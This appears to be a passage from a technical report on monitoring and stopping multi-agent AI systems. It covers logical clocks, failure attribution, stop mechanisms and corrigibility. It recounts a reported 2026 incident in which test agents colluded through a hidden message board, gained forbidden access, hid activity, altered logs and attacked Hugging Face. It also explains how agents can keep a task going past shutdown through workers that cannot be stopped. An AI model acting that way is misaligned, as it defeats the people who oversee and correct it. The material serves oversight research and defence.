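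*Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (Lamport, 1978) showed how to order events without relying on clock time. One event happened before another if the same agent did both in that order, if the first is the sending of a message and the second its receipt, or if a chain of such steps connects them. Events that no chain connects are called concurrent.

To record this order, each agent keeps a counter, adds one for every event, and attaches the current number to each message it sends. The receiver sets its counter to one more than the larger of its own number and the message's. If worker 41 sends its report at 7 while worker 17's counter is at 3, worker 17 records the receipt as 8. A cause always gets a lower number than its effect, but a lower number doesn't prove that one event caused another, because concurrent events can also get different numbers. A later version,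 the vector clock, keeps a separate counter for every agent and can tell whether one event could have affected another or the two were concurrent.

Both methods work only if the logs include every route by which agents can influence one another. If worker 41 leaves a note in a shared folder and worker 17 reads it, the logs have to record the note as a message, or two connected events will look unrelated.

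#### A snapshot of two workers

Finding the system's current state is difficult because a program can't read all the workers at exactly the same instant, and some of the work may be in messages that haven't arrived. Suppose worker 17 has six jobs and worker 41 has four. A program reads worker 17 and counts six jobs. Worker 17 then passes two of them to worker 41. The program reads worker 41, counts six more, and gets a total of twelve instead of ten. If it had read both workers while the two jobs were on their way, it would have counted eight.

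Chandy and Lamport (1985), in *Distributed Snapshots*, showed how to get a consistent picture without stopping the work. Their method assumes that no message is lost and that messages from one agent to another arrive in the order in which the agent sent them. With two workers, it can run as follows:

1. Worker 17 records that it has six jobs and sends worker 41 a marker, a message that means "record your state now".
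2. Worker 17 carries on and passes two jobs to worker 41. These travel behind the marker.
3. Before the marker arrives, worker 41 passes one job to worker 17 and has three left.
4. The marker arrives. Worker 41 records three jobs and sends a marker back.
5. Worker 17 receives the one job, followed by worker 41's marker. It records that job as in transit, because it arrived after worker 17 had recorded its own state but before the marker.

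The snapshot contains ten jobs, recorded as six, three and one in transit. It doesn't count the two jobs sent after the first marker twice, because worker 41 recorded its state before they arrived. In a larger group, every agent records its state when it first receives a marker and immediately sends markers to all the agents it can write to. It then records what arrives from each other agent until that agent's marker arrives.

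The two workers were never in exactly the state that the snapshot shows, because worker 17 had already given away two jobs when worker 41 sent one. But those two events were concurrent, and the workers would have passed through this state if the events had happened in the other order.

A snapshot is therefore reliable for detecting conditions that, once true, stay true. If it shows two workers each waiting for the other, they are still waiting. The same reasoning can be used to prove that all work has ended. A snapshot is much less useful for detecting a brief danger, such as a minute without any backup, because the danger can begin and end between two snapshots. Every agent and connection must also take part. If an outside payment company is processing a refund, it won't record its state when a marker arrives, so the refund may be missing from the snapshot.

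### Whose mistake was it?

After a cascade like the one that began when worker 41 restored an outdated database, the company needs to know which worker's instructions to change.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether language models can answer such questions. They collected 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. For each failure, experts identified the decisive error, the earliest mistake that, if corrected, would have led to success. In the example, the decisive error is worker 41's restoration. Three experts needed about 84 hours in total, or 27 minutes per failure, and each was unsure of 15% to 30% of their judgements.

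The best automatic method identified the agent responsible for a failure 53.5% of the time. A different method was best at finding the exact step that caused the failure, but it was right only 14.2% of the time, compared with about 12% for a random choice. Accuracy fell as the logs grew longer, and for logs of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods found almost none of the decisive steps. The methods were more useful for finding patterns across many failures. In the one system where the researchers tested this, all three correctly identified the agent that most often caused failures.

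Results have since improved. The tests in the table use different failures and models, so only rows from the same study are directly comparable.

| Test | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best result for each column | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues, agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Chen and colleagues, full records | 66% | 30% |
| Deng and colleagues, Zhang's failures, older method | 62.5% | 17.9% |
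| Deng and colleagues, Zhang's failures, new method | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Deng and colleagues, planted errors, new method | 85.4% | 80.3% |

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the difficulty to incomplete records. Zhang and colleagues' logs contain what each agent wrote but not what it had read. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of those failures, even a developer could not reliably tell which agent was at fault. They collected 220 new failures with full records, and the program's accuracy rose considerably. When it could also rerun the system from a suspect step, it found the correct step 33% of the time.

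*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first has a model work out which steps used information from which earlier ones, then traces the failure back along these links. In one case, an agent retrieved a table of films, a second agent overlooked one of them when comparing two rankings, and the team answered five instead of six. The method correctly blamed the second agent, because the table it had received included the missing film. The high scores in the last row come from a benchmark that, according to *ReCast* (2026), inserts one known error into a successful run, so its failures have a clear source, which real failures may not.

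Experts often disagree about which step caused a failure. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts examined 289 records and disagreed in up to about 60% of cases. One expert might think an agent should have searched the web first, while another might consider its decision to write code reasonable. The paper concludes that scores in earlier tests of failure attribution were low mostly because the tests assumed a single right answer.

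Which agent is responsible also depends on the definition of responsibility. Suppose a checker should have verified the date on the database copy but missed the error. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, worker 41 is still responsible. Under Chen and colleagues' definition, the checker is responsible, because the team could have recovered until the checker missed the error. The company may need to correct both the worker and the checker.

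All these tests also assume that agents act one at a time. When 60 workers act at once, there may be no agreed order of steps to search. Identifying the agent also doesn't establish which person is responsible for it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that agents act too quickly and too often for the legally responsible person to supervise them, especially when that person is responsible for many agents.

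### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, agents the company was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets. The agents were taking a very difficult test of hacking skill called ExploitGym, with weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products have. OpenAI intended them to work separately, but they used an internal software store as a message board.

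The research organisations METR and Redwood Research identified about 1,200 agents that used the board, of which about 700 joined the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"* reports more than 70,000 messages. At ten seconds per message, one person would need 194 hours to read them, or nearly five working weeks.

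Nobody had designed a controller to direct these agents, and OpenAI says that no human directed the dangerous actions. The agents divided the work themselves. Forlini reports that one of them often coordinated the others' efforts to hide what they were doing. OpenAI had not authorized it to take on this role.

Agents with separate tasks became interdependent without anyone planning it. They relied on one another's discoveries, waited for one another's permission, and adopted one another's goals. They also got in one another's way, and one complained that others were blocking its queue. Another agent recognised that it should not harm a real company and paused, but it continued after a fellow agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline.

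People at OpenAI noticed several signs long before they understood what was happening. The dates below come from OpenAI's account, except for the June alert, which comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, citing OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first note for other agents |
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using the board and agents gaining forbidden internet access |
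| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff let the test continue |
| 4–8 July | Heavy agent activity causes an outage. Staff rebuild the store, which erases the board, and agents set up a new one |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face and extend their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack |

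The break-in was therefore detected eight days after it began. The people in charge of the response in early July didn't know about the message board, although another team had seen signs of it in May. Nobody had combined the evidence each group held.

The number of agents may not have made the attack impossible to detect. OpenAI already had programs that read agents' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it did not run them on these tests. It says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but this is the company's own estimate, made after it had used the incident to improve its monitoring methods. Some agents wrote plainly that they had left their assigned task, so a program reading one agent at a time could have caught part of the problem.

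A RAND expert told CBS News that the capabilities of such swarms are ahead of people's ability to monitor them. The delay is consistent with this, but the monitor was not running, so the delay is weak evidence of what monitoring can achieve. The independent evidence is also limited, because METR and Redwood examined only the week of 7 to 13 July and used transcripts that OpenAI supplied.

OpenAI has since changed its rules for the most severe alerts. Staff must now pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under this rule, staff who were still unsure about an alert like the one in June would have to pause the activity.

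### When division makes oversight easier

Some researchers argue that many agents can be easier to oversee than one. In a well-known case for this view, *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler described advanced AI as a collection of services with bounded tasks rather than a single general agent. He argued that people don't have to understand how each service works inside if they can see its task, inputs and outputs. He also argued that designers can prevent AI systems from colluding, for instance by using diverse systems, giving them opposed jobs such as proposing and criticising, and limiting what they know about one another.

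Narrow roles make misconduct easier to recognise. Worker 17 never needs customer data, so a single attempt to read it is enough to raise an alarm. If one agent did every repair, it would often have a legitimate reason to read that data, and a program could not easily tell a proper request from an improper one.

Dividing the work also makes some of the reasoning visible. A single agent can carry a conclusion from one step to the next without stating it, but a worker has to write what it passes on in a message. A person or program can read the message and stop it before the next worker acts, although the message may not be truthful. The messages in the Hugging Face incident used ordinary English phrases, and investigators could reconstruct much of what the agents had done.

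Short tasks are easier to review too. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of 17 developers, reports that the developers gave agents fairly small tasks, which made the work easier to check afterwards. Twelve of them worked for the same company, so the finding may not apply widely. But short tasks also produce short logs, and models find errors more reliably in short logs.

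Chen and colleagues' results also give no sign that having several agents made diagnosis harder. With full records, their method correctly identified the step at fault in about 31% of failures for each of two multi-agent systems, and in 30% for a system built around a single agent. The systems did different tasks, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

Agents can also check one another. During the Hugging Face incident, some agents declined to take part, one refused a proposal to email an outsider, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. These objections did not stop the attack, because the agents that objected could not block the others. Reviewers built on the same model may also share a blind spot.

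Drexler's argument holds best when the jobs are separate, software enforces each worker's permissions, and every message passes through a channel that the company records. In the running example, 60 assignments and 60 reports make 120 messages, which an engineer could read in an hour at 30 seconds each. If the 60 workers could all write to one another, there would be 1,770 pairs, and reading just one message from each pair would take nearly 15 hours.

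A single agent is easier to oversee than several when each step of a job depends heavily on the one before, because its log contains the whole history in order. Splitting the job adds handovers, and a reviewer has to piece the history together from several logs. A single agent is also easier to oversee than several workers that can freely change shared files, or whose roles are so broad that almost any action could be legitimate.

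The agents in the Hugging Face incident had neither the narrow roles Drexler describes nor effective separation, so the incident doesn't refute his argument. But it shows that a company can't assume its agents are separate just because it gave them separate tasks.

### What the company has to record

To monitor the system as a whole, the company needs records that connect the workers' logs.

| What to record | What it helps to find out |
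|---|---|
| Everything each worker received, including instructions and messages | Whether the worker made a mistake or was misinformed |
| Its outputs, tool calls and their results | Whether it did what it reported |
| Its model, permissions and version of the manual | Whether several failures have a common cause |
| Event counters, and which messages and files each step used | Which later steps relied on a mistake |
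| All use of shared folders, stores and databases | Whether workers have a connection that nobody planned |
| Combined totals, such as remaining backups and jobs in transit | Harm that no single log reveals |
| Who approved an action, and who answers for the worker | Who must respond when something goes wrong |

Inputs are an especially important part of the records. When Chen and colleagues removed them, the share of correctly identified steps fell from 30% to 19%. Removing the description of the system and its settings instead lowered it to 23%. When dependencies are not recorded, errors later take longer to detect and are harder to attribute, a problem Wang and colleagues call "observability debt".

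A program outside the workers' control should write these records as each action happens, and the company should store them where workers cannot change them. According to Forlini, the agents in the Hugging Face incident put considerable effort into altering the logs of their own actions.

Complete records add to the volume problem. If 60 repairs take 30 steps each and every step has 5,000 tokens of input, one night produces nine million tokens. A person would need about 450 hours to read that, even though it is only about 36 megabytes of text. The five developers interviewed for *InconLens* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) wanted to start with an overview and open the raw logs only where something looked wrong. The overview should come at least partly from direct measurements, such as test results and the number of backups, because a summary of the workers' reports would repeat any mistakes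 in them.

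## How to stop many agents and know that they have stopped

Workers can keep running after their controller has stopped. Suppose an engineer discovers at 2:15 one night that the repair manual contains a command that deletes the wrong folder. Sixty workers are making repairs, and any of them may reach that command. The engineer orders the system to stop. The controller halts within a second and its status changes to "stopped", but the workers can go on deleting folders.

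### What remains after the controller halts

Stopping the controller doesn't stop the work that agents have already begun or revoke their permission to do it. Messages, queued jobs and started actions, known as in-flight work, can still take effect after their sender has stopped.

| What remains at 2:16 | Why the controller's halt does not end it |
|---|---|
| 60 workers with repairs to make | Each has a goal, some limits and up to twenty minutes before it must report |
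| 30 routine updates in a shared queue | Idle workers take jobs from the queue without asking the controller |
| A restart of server 212 at 3:00 | The server's own timer triggers it |
| A clean-up program that worker 17 launched | It runs on the server, separately from the worker |
| A password that worker 41 gave to a backup program | It stays valid until morning |
| A refund that a worker sent to the payment company | Another company's computers are now processing it |

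Stopping an agent can start new work. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) gives the example of a program that begins a task when it no longer receives a regular signal from an agent. A standby database, for instance, might take over when worker 41 stops sending its signal. The company would have to disable that trigger before stopping worker 41. If customers need a service that a worker runs, a trusted replacement has to take over before the company stops that worker.

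Lu proposes keeping a protected record of everything each agent starts or delegates, including schedules and permissions. A shutdown program uses this record to cancel jobs, disable schedules and withdraw access. A separate verifier then looks for running processes, pending tasks and remaining permissions. If the record has gaps, the company may have to stop unrelated work because it can't tell which jobs belong together. Lu's design is for testing AI agents safely, and Lu reports no trial of it. In the running example, the record should sit outside the controller, because if only the controller knows which jobs it has assigned, halting it first makes those jobs harder to find.

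### Getting the order to every worker

The engineer next sends the stop order to the workers themselves. If each worker independently receives it with probability 99.9%, all 100 receive it 90% of the time. With 1,000 workers, the chance falls to 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. On average, only one of the 1,000 misses the order, but a single worker with the faulty manual can delete a folder. Reaching all 1,000 in one attempt with 99% probability would require each delivery to succeed 99.999% of the time.

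Sending the order again is an easy remedy for random losses. If the engineer sends it twice, a given worker has a one-in-a-million chance of missing both copies, and all 1,000 workers receive at least one copy 99.9% of the time. Extra copies do no harm, because a worker that has already stopped can ignore them.

Retries don't help with a worker that nobody can reach. Suppose each worker has a 0.1% chance of losing contact with the engineer for the whole night. However often the engineer repeats the order, the chance of reaching all 1,000 workers stays at 37%. A worker that has lost contact may still be connected to the server it is repairing.

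Workers can confirm that they have stopped, which tells the engineer which ones to contact again. If a worker doesn't reply, the order may not have arrived, the worker may have crashed, or it may have stopped but its reply was lost. The engineer can't tell these cases apart, so it is safest to assume that a silent worker is still running.

Even a delivered order may not take effect at once. Agents usually read new messages between steps, so if worker 41 has just started an eight-minute command to restore the database, it may not see the order until the command ends. A worker that has stopped can also start again when it receives a message from one that is still running, as one agent did in the Hugging Face incident.

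### Why "all idle" does not mean finished

Suppose the order has told workers to finish the step they are on and take no new assignments from the controller. A checking program now asks each worker whether it is idle:

- At 2:20:00, worker 17 answers that it is idle.
- At 2:20:01, worker 41 finishes its step, sends worker 17 a request to reopen the shop, and becomes idle.
- At 2:20:02, worker 41 answers that it is idle.
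- At 2:20:03, the request arrives and worker 17 starts work.

Both answers were true, but work remained. Asking both workers at 2:20:02 would not have helped, because the request was in transit between them at that moment. A consistent snapshot would include the request, but the program would have to keep taking snapshots until one showed no work left.

#### The Dijkstra–Scholten method

The computer scientists Edsger Dijkstra and Carel Scholten published a method in 1980 that detects the end of the work without repeated questions. It assumes that all work begins with one participant, here the controller, and that an idle worker becomes active only when it receives a message. Each participant counts the messages it has sent that nobody has acknowledged yet. The rules are:

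- When a worker without a parent receives a message, the sender becomes its parent. The worker holds back the acknowledgement of that message.
- A worker that already has a parent acknowledges every further message immediately.
- When a worker is idle and its count is zero, it sends its parent the acknowledgement it held back. It then has no parent.
- When the controller is idle and its count is zero, all the work has ended.

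The method handles the two workers as follows:

1. The controller tells worker 41 to restore the database, so the controller's count is 1. Worker 41 records the controller as its parent.
2. Worker 41 restores the database, asks worker 17 to reopen the shop, and becomes idle. Worker 41's count is now 1.
3. While the request is in transit, both workers are idle. Worker 41 can't acknowledge the controller's message yet, because its own count isn't zero. The controller's count therefore stays at 1, which correctly indicates that work remains.
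4. Worker 17 receives the request and records worker 41 as its parent. It asks worker 41 for the date of the database copy, and worker 41 replies. Each already has a parent, so each acknowledges the other's message immediately.
5. Worker 17 reopens the shop and becomes idle. Its count is zero, so it sends worker 41 the acknowledgement it held back.
6. Worker 41 is idle and its count has fallen to zero, so it acknowledges the controller's message. The controller's count is zero too, and the work has ended.

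With this method, the controller can't conclude too early that the work has ended. While a message is in transit, its sender's count stays above zero, so the sender can't yet acknowledge its parent's message. The parent's count therefore also stays above zero, and so on up to the controller. The method requires one acknowledgement for every message.

The method detects that work has ended but doesn't end it. For a quick stop, workers that have received the order should acknowledge new requests without carrying them out, so that the counts fall to zero. The controller should stop assigning work but has to keep counting until then, because if it halts first, nobody receives the last acknowledgement. If worker 17 crashes before acknowledging, the count never reaches zero and the company never gets confirmation that work has stopped, which is at least safer than a false confirmation.

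A count of zero also covers only the messages that participants count. Zhu and Wang (2026) point out in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* that a password, a timer or a prepared payment can still cause an effect when every process is idle. The 3:00 restart of server 212 breaks the method's assumption that only messages start work.

### Stop functions in six agent frameworks

Many developers rely on the stop functions of their agent framework. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, July 2026) tested whether these functions do what their names suggest in six frameworks. Khan wrote small programs without a language model, in which a tool added an entry to a log when a real tool would send an email or take a payment. Before each test, Khan defined what would count as a failure, such as a log entry that appeared after the program had reported a cancellation.

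| Framework | Action during an approval pause | Action after cancellation | Action after a reported timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes, from a background thread | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | Yes, from a background thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | Yes, from a background thread | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | Yes, from a background thread | No |
| CrewAI | Not applicable | Yes, from a background thread | No, but the action finished before the timeout appeared |
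| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An approval pause is meant to hold an action until a person decides. All five frameworks with such a pause suspended only the branch that was waiting for approval. An action on a parallel branch went ahead, so a rejection came too late to stop it. CrewAI has no comparable pause, because it asks for a person's opinion only after the tool has run.

Cancellation failed when a tool ran in a background thread, which the framework could not interrupt. The framework reported the run as cancelled, but the tool then finished its action. Tools written so that Python could interrupt them stopped when cancelled in the three frameworks where Khan tested them. Khan also tested Temporal, a system for running long jobs reliably. A tool that regularly reported to Temporal received the cancellation and stopped, while one that never reported completed its action.

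The timeout results show that better behavior is possible. The OpenAI framework rejects a time limit on a tool it can't interrupt, so developers discover the problem before they rely on the limit. LangGraph and Microsoft's framework had no built-in time limit for a whole run, so Khan tested them with external limits.

When Khan generated and ran 1,000 random LangGraph workflows, the approval problem affected only actions that were parallel to the approval request and in the same step. All 577 of these went ahead during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions in later steps did, nor did any of the 363 actions that came after the approval on the same path. A developer can therefore avoid this fault by placing a deletion after the approval request rather than alongside it.

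#### The live runs

Khan then connected four language models to LangGraph and gave them three tasks that were likely to trigger the fault. In 215 of 1,200 runs, or 18%, an action took effect during the approval pause. This happened in 133 of 300 runs with GPT-4o, 56 of 300 with Llama 3.3 70B, 26 of 300 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with a DeepSeek model. The rates differed only because some models requested a consequential action together with another one more often than others did. Whenever a model did so, the consequential action went ahead. With GPT-4o, the fault also appeared in 121 of 300 runs on LlamaIndex and 143 of 300 on LangGraph.js.

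All 215 cases concern approval pauses. The evidence on cancellation comes from the small programs without a model, so the 18% does not measure how often an agent carries on after a run is cancelled.

It is also not a rate for everyday use. On customer-service tasks written by other researchers, GPT-4o and Claude produced 71 batches of tool requests containing a consequential action, and none of these also contained a harmless lookup. Nine of the 52 batches from GPT-4o contained two or more consequential actions. When Khan chose tasks that call for two separate actions, such as releasing a program and announcing the release, GPT-4o requested both at once in all 500 runs. How often the fault matters therefore depends heavily on the task. Khan also searched public bug reports and found 13 direct reports of related failures, but none in which a user noticed that an action had gone ahead during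 an approval pause.

### A gate in front of every action

Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a program that runs outside the framework. Before a tool acts, it submits the action to the gate with the name of the run and a fixed name for the action, such as "refund order 5512". The tool goes ahead only if the gate releases the action. The gate applies its rules in this order:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, refuse the action.
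2. If the gate has already released this action, refuse it as a duplicate.
3. If a person has rejected it, refuse it.
4. If it needs approval, hold it until a person decides.
5. Otherwise, release it.

With the gate in place, no action took effect during the pause in any of the 1,200 runs. In tests without a live model, the gate also blocked late actions after cancellation in all six frameworks.

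The gate largely avoids the delivery problem, because the engineer cancels the run once, at the gate, instead of having to reach 1,000 workers. An unreachable worker can keep computing and using tokens, but the gate won't release its next deletion.

This holds only if every action passes through the gate, which security engineers call complete mediation. If a developer forgets to connect one tool, that tool can act without permission. Khan reduces this risk by having the operating system block every network connection except the one to the gate, so a forgotten tool fails with an error. Shared files and messages between programs on the same machine need further restrictions. Worker 17's clean-up program deletes local files, so a network block alone would not stop it.

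If the gate fails, tools have to refuse to act, so a broken gate would stop all 60 repairs. A working gate causes little disruption. In 20 customer-service conversations, it released all 20 legitimate changes the agent submitted, typically delaying each by about a millisecond. Khan designed both the gate and the tests, so an independent trial on a company's real tools would be stronger evidence.

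### Withdrawing one grant across several services

A company may not be able to put its own gate in front of every service. The payment company decides which refunds to accept, and the cloud provider decides which requests its servers accept. Zhu and Wang's protocol, published in September 2026, is meant for work that spans several such services.

Its goal is quiescence, the state in which no further effect can occur under a given grant of authority. Zhu and Wang call it "root-scoped" because it concerns one original grant, the root, and everything that derives its permission from it. Work under other grants can continue. Suppose the engineer authorised the night's repairs under grant 7. The protocol then works as follows:

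1. **Withdraw the grant.** A central ledger marks grant 7 as retired. From then on, nobody can issue or widen a permission under it. The ledger also fixes the list of services to check and the list of messages already in transit. Workers that hold permissions can still use them at this point.
2. **Separate shared work.** Worker 41 may also be making a backup that the accounting department authorised under grant 8. The backup can continue if grant 8 is sufficient by itself and the system explicitly reauthorises the same operation under it. A job that needs both grants has to stop.
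3. **Bar the places where effects occur.** Each database, server and payment service sets up a barrier that refuses new actions under grant 7. It also reports every relevant action that it accepted before the barrier, and confirms that nothing further can follow from those actions.
4. **Account for messages in transit.** Every message has its own identity, and its recipient must have accepted it, refused it or let it expire under an enforced deadline. Comparing totals would be less reliable, because one lost message and one duplicate could cancel out.
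5. **Give a verdict.** "Stopped" requires complete evidence from every service on the list. "Not stopped" means that there is proof of remaining work, such as a job that is still open. "Unknown" means that evidence is missing or contradictory.

An "unknown" status never changes to "stopped" just because time has passed. Zhu and Wang show why some cases have to stay unknown. Suppose the payment company offers no list of pending refunds and no way to block them. There may be nothing pending, or a refund may go out in an hour. The engineer sees the same evidence either way, so a method that reported "stopped" would be wrong if a refund was pending.

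Zhu and Wang prove that the protocol never wrongly answers "stopped", provided that the list of services is complete, their reports are truthful, and their barriers work. If the list leaves out a database, the answer "stopped" doesn't cover it. Many current services could not supply the evidence that the protocol needs. MCP, which connects agents with tools, and A2A, which connects agents with one another, treat cancellation as a request that the other side tries to carry out.

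The test was very small. It consisted of 17 cases on local software, with harmless records in place of real effects and no outside service. The most informative cases used an action that a worker had scheduled before the stop:

| What the test did | Late action |
|---|---|
| Cancelled the task and received confirmation | Went through in 2 of 2 cases |
| Withdrew the grant, but set up no barrier | Went through in 1 of 1 |
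| Withdrew the grant and set up a barrier | Refused in 2 of 2 |
| Did both, then restarted the system | Refused in 1 of 1 |
| Did both while another process had outdated information | Refused in 1 of 1 |

Two further cases with missing evidence correctly produced "unknown". A separate checking program by Zhu and Wang matched all 17 outcomes and rejected 44 records that they had deliberately altered. These results show that the software follows its rules, but not how the protocol would perform with 1,000 workers or a real payment company.

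### Leases

A lease is permission to act that expires unless someone renews it. Leases help stop workers that the controller can't reach, because they expire without any message being sent. Suppose each worker has a ten-minute lease and the controller renews it every two minutes. If the renewals end at 2:15, every lease expires by 2:25. A worker without a network connection can't receive a renewal, so it loses its permission too.

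The drawback is that an accidental controller outage also stops the workers. If the controller crashes at 2:15 and returns at 2:45, workers with ten-minute leases each lose 20 to 22 minutes of work. A longer lease would keep them working through the outage but would also delay a deliberate stop. The table compares three lease lengths for 100 workers whose leases are renewed five times per lease period.

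| Length of lease | Longest time until authority ends after the last renewal | Work lost per worker in a 30-minute outage | Renewals per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1 minute | about 29 minutes | 500 |
| 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 20–22 minutes | 50 |
| 60 minutes | 60 minutes | none | about 8 |

The company can give different permissions leases of different lengths. A worker might have an hour to read logs but only one minute to delete files. During a long outage, the worker would have to stop deleting files but could continue diagnosis, and in a deliberate stop it would lose the dangerous permission first.

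Work can continue past a lease's time limit in several ways. A faulty worker might ignore its own deadline, so the database or server should check the lease. A clock that runs 1% slow stretches a ten-minute lease by six seconds. If a service checks the lease only when an action begins, a 40-minute restoration that starts just before 2:25 can continue until 3:05. Permissions that a worker passes on can also outlast its lease. The password that worker 41 gave to the backup program is valid until morning, regardless of when worker 41's lease expires. Zhu and Wang therefore accept an expired lease as evidence that work has stopped only if the clock is trusted, its error has a known limit, and the lease covers all the work that derives from it.

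The controller also can't be the only program in charge of renewals, because a faulty controller may keep renewing every lease. A small separate program should issue the controller's own lease, and no worker's lease should expire later than the controller's.

### What each method proves

| Evidence | What it proves | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| A worker confirms the stop order | The worker received the order | Programs it launched and messages it sent can take effect |
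| A process has ended | That process is no longer running | Queued jobs, timers and other processes can continue |
| A service has withdrawn a password | The service no longer accepts that password | Other passwords still work, and accepted jobs can finish |
| The Dijkstra–Scholten count is zero | No counted work or message remains | Timers and outside services can start something new |
| The gate has cancelled the run | The gate will release no further action from that run | Tools that bypass the gate can act |
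| A lease has expired | Services that check it refuse new actions | Earlier actions can finish, and permissions without an expiry date remain |
| The protocol's verdict is "stopped" | No listed service will accept another action under the grant | Services missing from the list can still act |

A worker's confirmation is the easiest of these to obtain, but it is the weakest evidence. The protocol's result is the strongest, but it requires every service to cooperate. The engineer at 2:15 should first block deletions at the gate and the servers, which protects the remaining folders even from workers that never receive the stop order. The engineer can then stop the workers, clear the queue and disable the timers. Leases limit how long any missed worker can continue. Message counts and an independent check show whether work remains.

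None of the methods can undo effects that have already occurred. A barrier at 2:15 can't bring back a folder that a worker deleted at 2:14, or recall an email or customer data that has left the company. The company may be able to restore the folder from a backup or ask a customer to return a refund, but these are new actions and need new permission because the old grant is no longer valid.

Stopping can also leave an operation half done. Khan gives the example of a payment service that reserves a customer's money and then collects it. If the gate allows the reservation but refuses the collection, the money stays reserved until someone cancels the reservation. A database stopped halfway through a restoration may be in a worse state than before the restoration began. For each operation with several steps, the company should decide beforehand whether a stop means finishing it, reversing it or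 leaving it for an engineer.

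## When robustness works against shutdown

The measures that keep a group of workers running through crashes can also keep it running when an engineer tries to shut it down. A program that monitors for lost workers detects only that a worker is missing, so it replaces one that an engineer has stopped just as it replaces one that has crashed.

### A supervisor that replaces stopped workers

Suppose the company also runs a supervisor, an ordinary program that keeps 100 workers running. At 2:15, the engineer who has discovered the faulty repair manual starts ending workers by hand:

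1. Every ten seconds, the supervisor counts the running workers and compares the number with its target of 100.
2. The engineer ends worker 17.
3. At its next check, the supervisor counts 99 workers, so it starts another with the same instructions and permissions.
4. The controller sees that worker 17's job is unfinished and gives it to the new worker, which reads the same faulty manual.

If the engineer ends one worker every two seconds, the supervisor finds five missing at each check and replaces them. After ten minutes, the engineer has ended 300 workers and about 100 are still running. Ending all the workers at once stops the work for ten seconds at most, until the supervisor's next check.

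The engineer has to change the supervisor's target instead of ending the workers directly. If the target is zero, the supervisor treats all 100 workers as surplus and ends them. It also ends any worker that starts again later, so the supervisor's persistence now helps the engineer. Some supervisors only start missing workers and never end surplus ones. With these, the engineer should set the target to zero first and then end the workers.

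Other programs may change the target back. An autoscaler, for example, raises the target when the queue of jobs grows, and stopping the workers makes the queue grow. Backup copies can also undo the change. If the company stores the target on three machines and uses the value that most of them hold, changing only one copy has no effect. Lu adds that saved instructions and altered configurations can restart work after a shutdown. A server that reads the old target from a file when it reboots would bring the workers back.

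Automatic replacement is still useful when only worker 17 is faulty, because a fresh worker can take over. It does harm when the fault is in something all the workers share, such as the manual. The supervisor can't tell these cases apart by counting, so the company needs a separate command that means "stop and do not replace".

### Agents that leave their task to others

A supervisor follows a fixed rule, and changing one number is enough to stop it. A controller that chooses actions by their expected results is harder to stop, because it may account for a possible shutdown when deciding which workers to create.

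Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists its creators' attempts to correct it or switch it off. They studied an agent with a shutdown button and set out five requirements for its goals:

- The agent shuts down when somebody presses the button.
- It has no incentive to prevent the press.
- It has no incentive to cause the press.
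- It creates other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
- Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

The requirement about created agents matters because an agent can accept its own shutdown and still get its task done. If the controller's only goal is to get the online shop working, and its workers will carry on without it, shutting it down would do little to hinder that goal, so the controller has no reason to resist. It would appear perfectly obedient if tested alone, but its workers would continue the repairs.

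Something similar happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. According to War on the Rocks' *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI*, some agents set traps to observe a presumed grader and passed the results to others, although they expected this might end their own runs. The commentary warns against interpreting this as loyalty. But the episode shows that an agent's willingness to stop is poor evidence that the group will stop.

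#### Why a balanced reward does not solve the problem

Designers can give an agent a normal goal and a separate shutdown goal that applies once somebody presses a shutdown button. If shutdown scores too low, the agent gains by preventing people from pressing the button. If shutdown scores too high, the agent gains by getting somebody to press the button, perhaps by doing something alarming.

Soares and colleagues examined utility indifference, a method that adjusts the score so that the agent expects the same total whether or not somebody presses the shutdown button. Let *N* be the score that an action earns on the normal goal if nobody presses the button, and *S* the score it earns on the shutdown goal if somebody does. After a press, the agent receives *S* plus an adjustment of *N* − *S*, which equals *N*. The agent therefore gains nothing by changing the chance of a press.

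But the adjustment also cancels any penalty for creating workers that can't be stopped. Suppose workers that obey a stop are slightly slower because they have to check for the signal:

| | Workers that obey a stop | Workers that ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| Normal goal, if nobody presses the button (*N*) | 99 | 100 |
| Shutdown goal, if somebody does (*S*) | 0 | −1,000 |
| Adjustment (*N* − *S*) | 99 | 1,100 |
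| Total after a press | 99 | 100 |

The controller chooses the workers that ignore the stop command, and even a penalty of a million would not change its choice. Soares and colleagues prove that an agent of this kind will not sacrifice any of its normal goal, however little, to keep the agents it creates stoppable.

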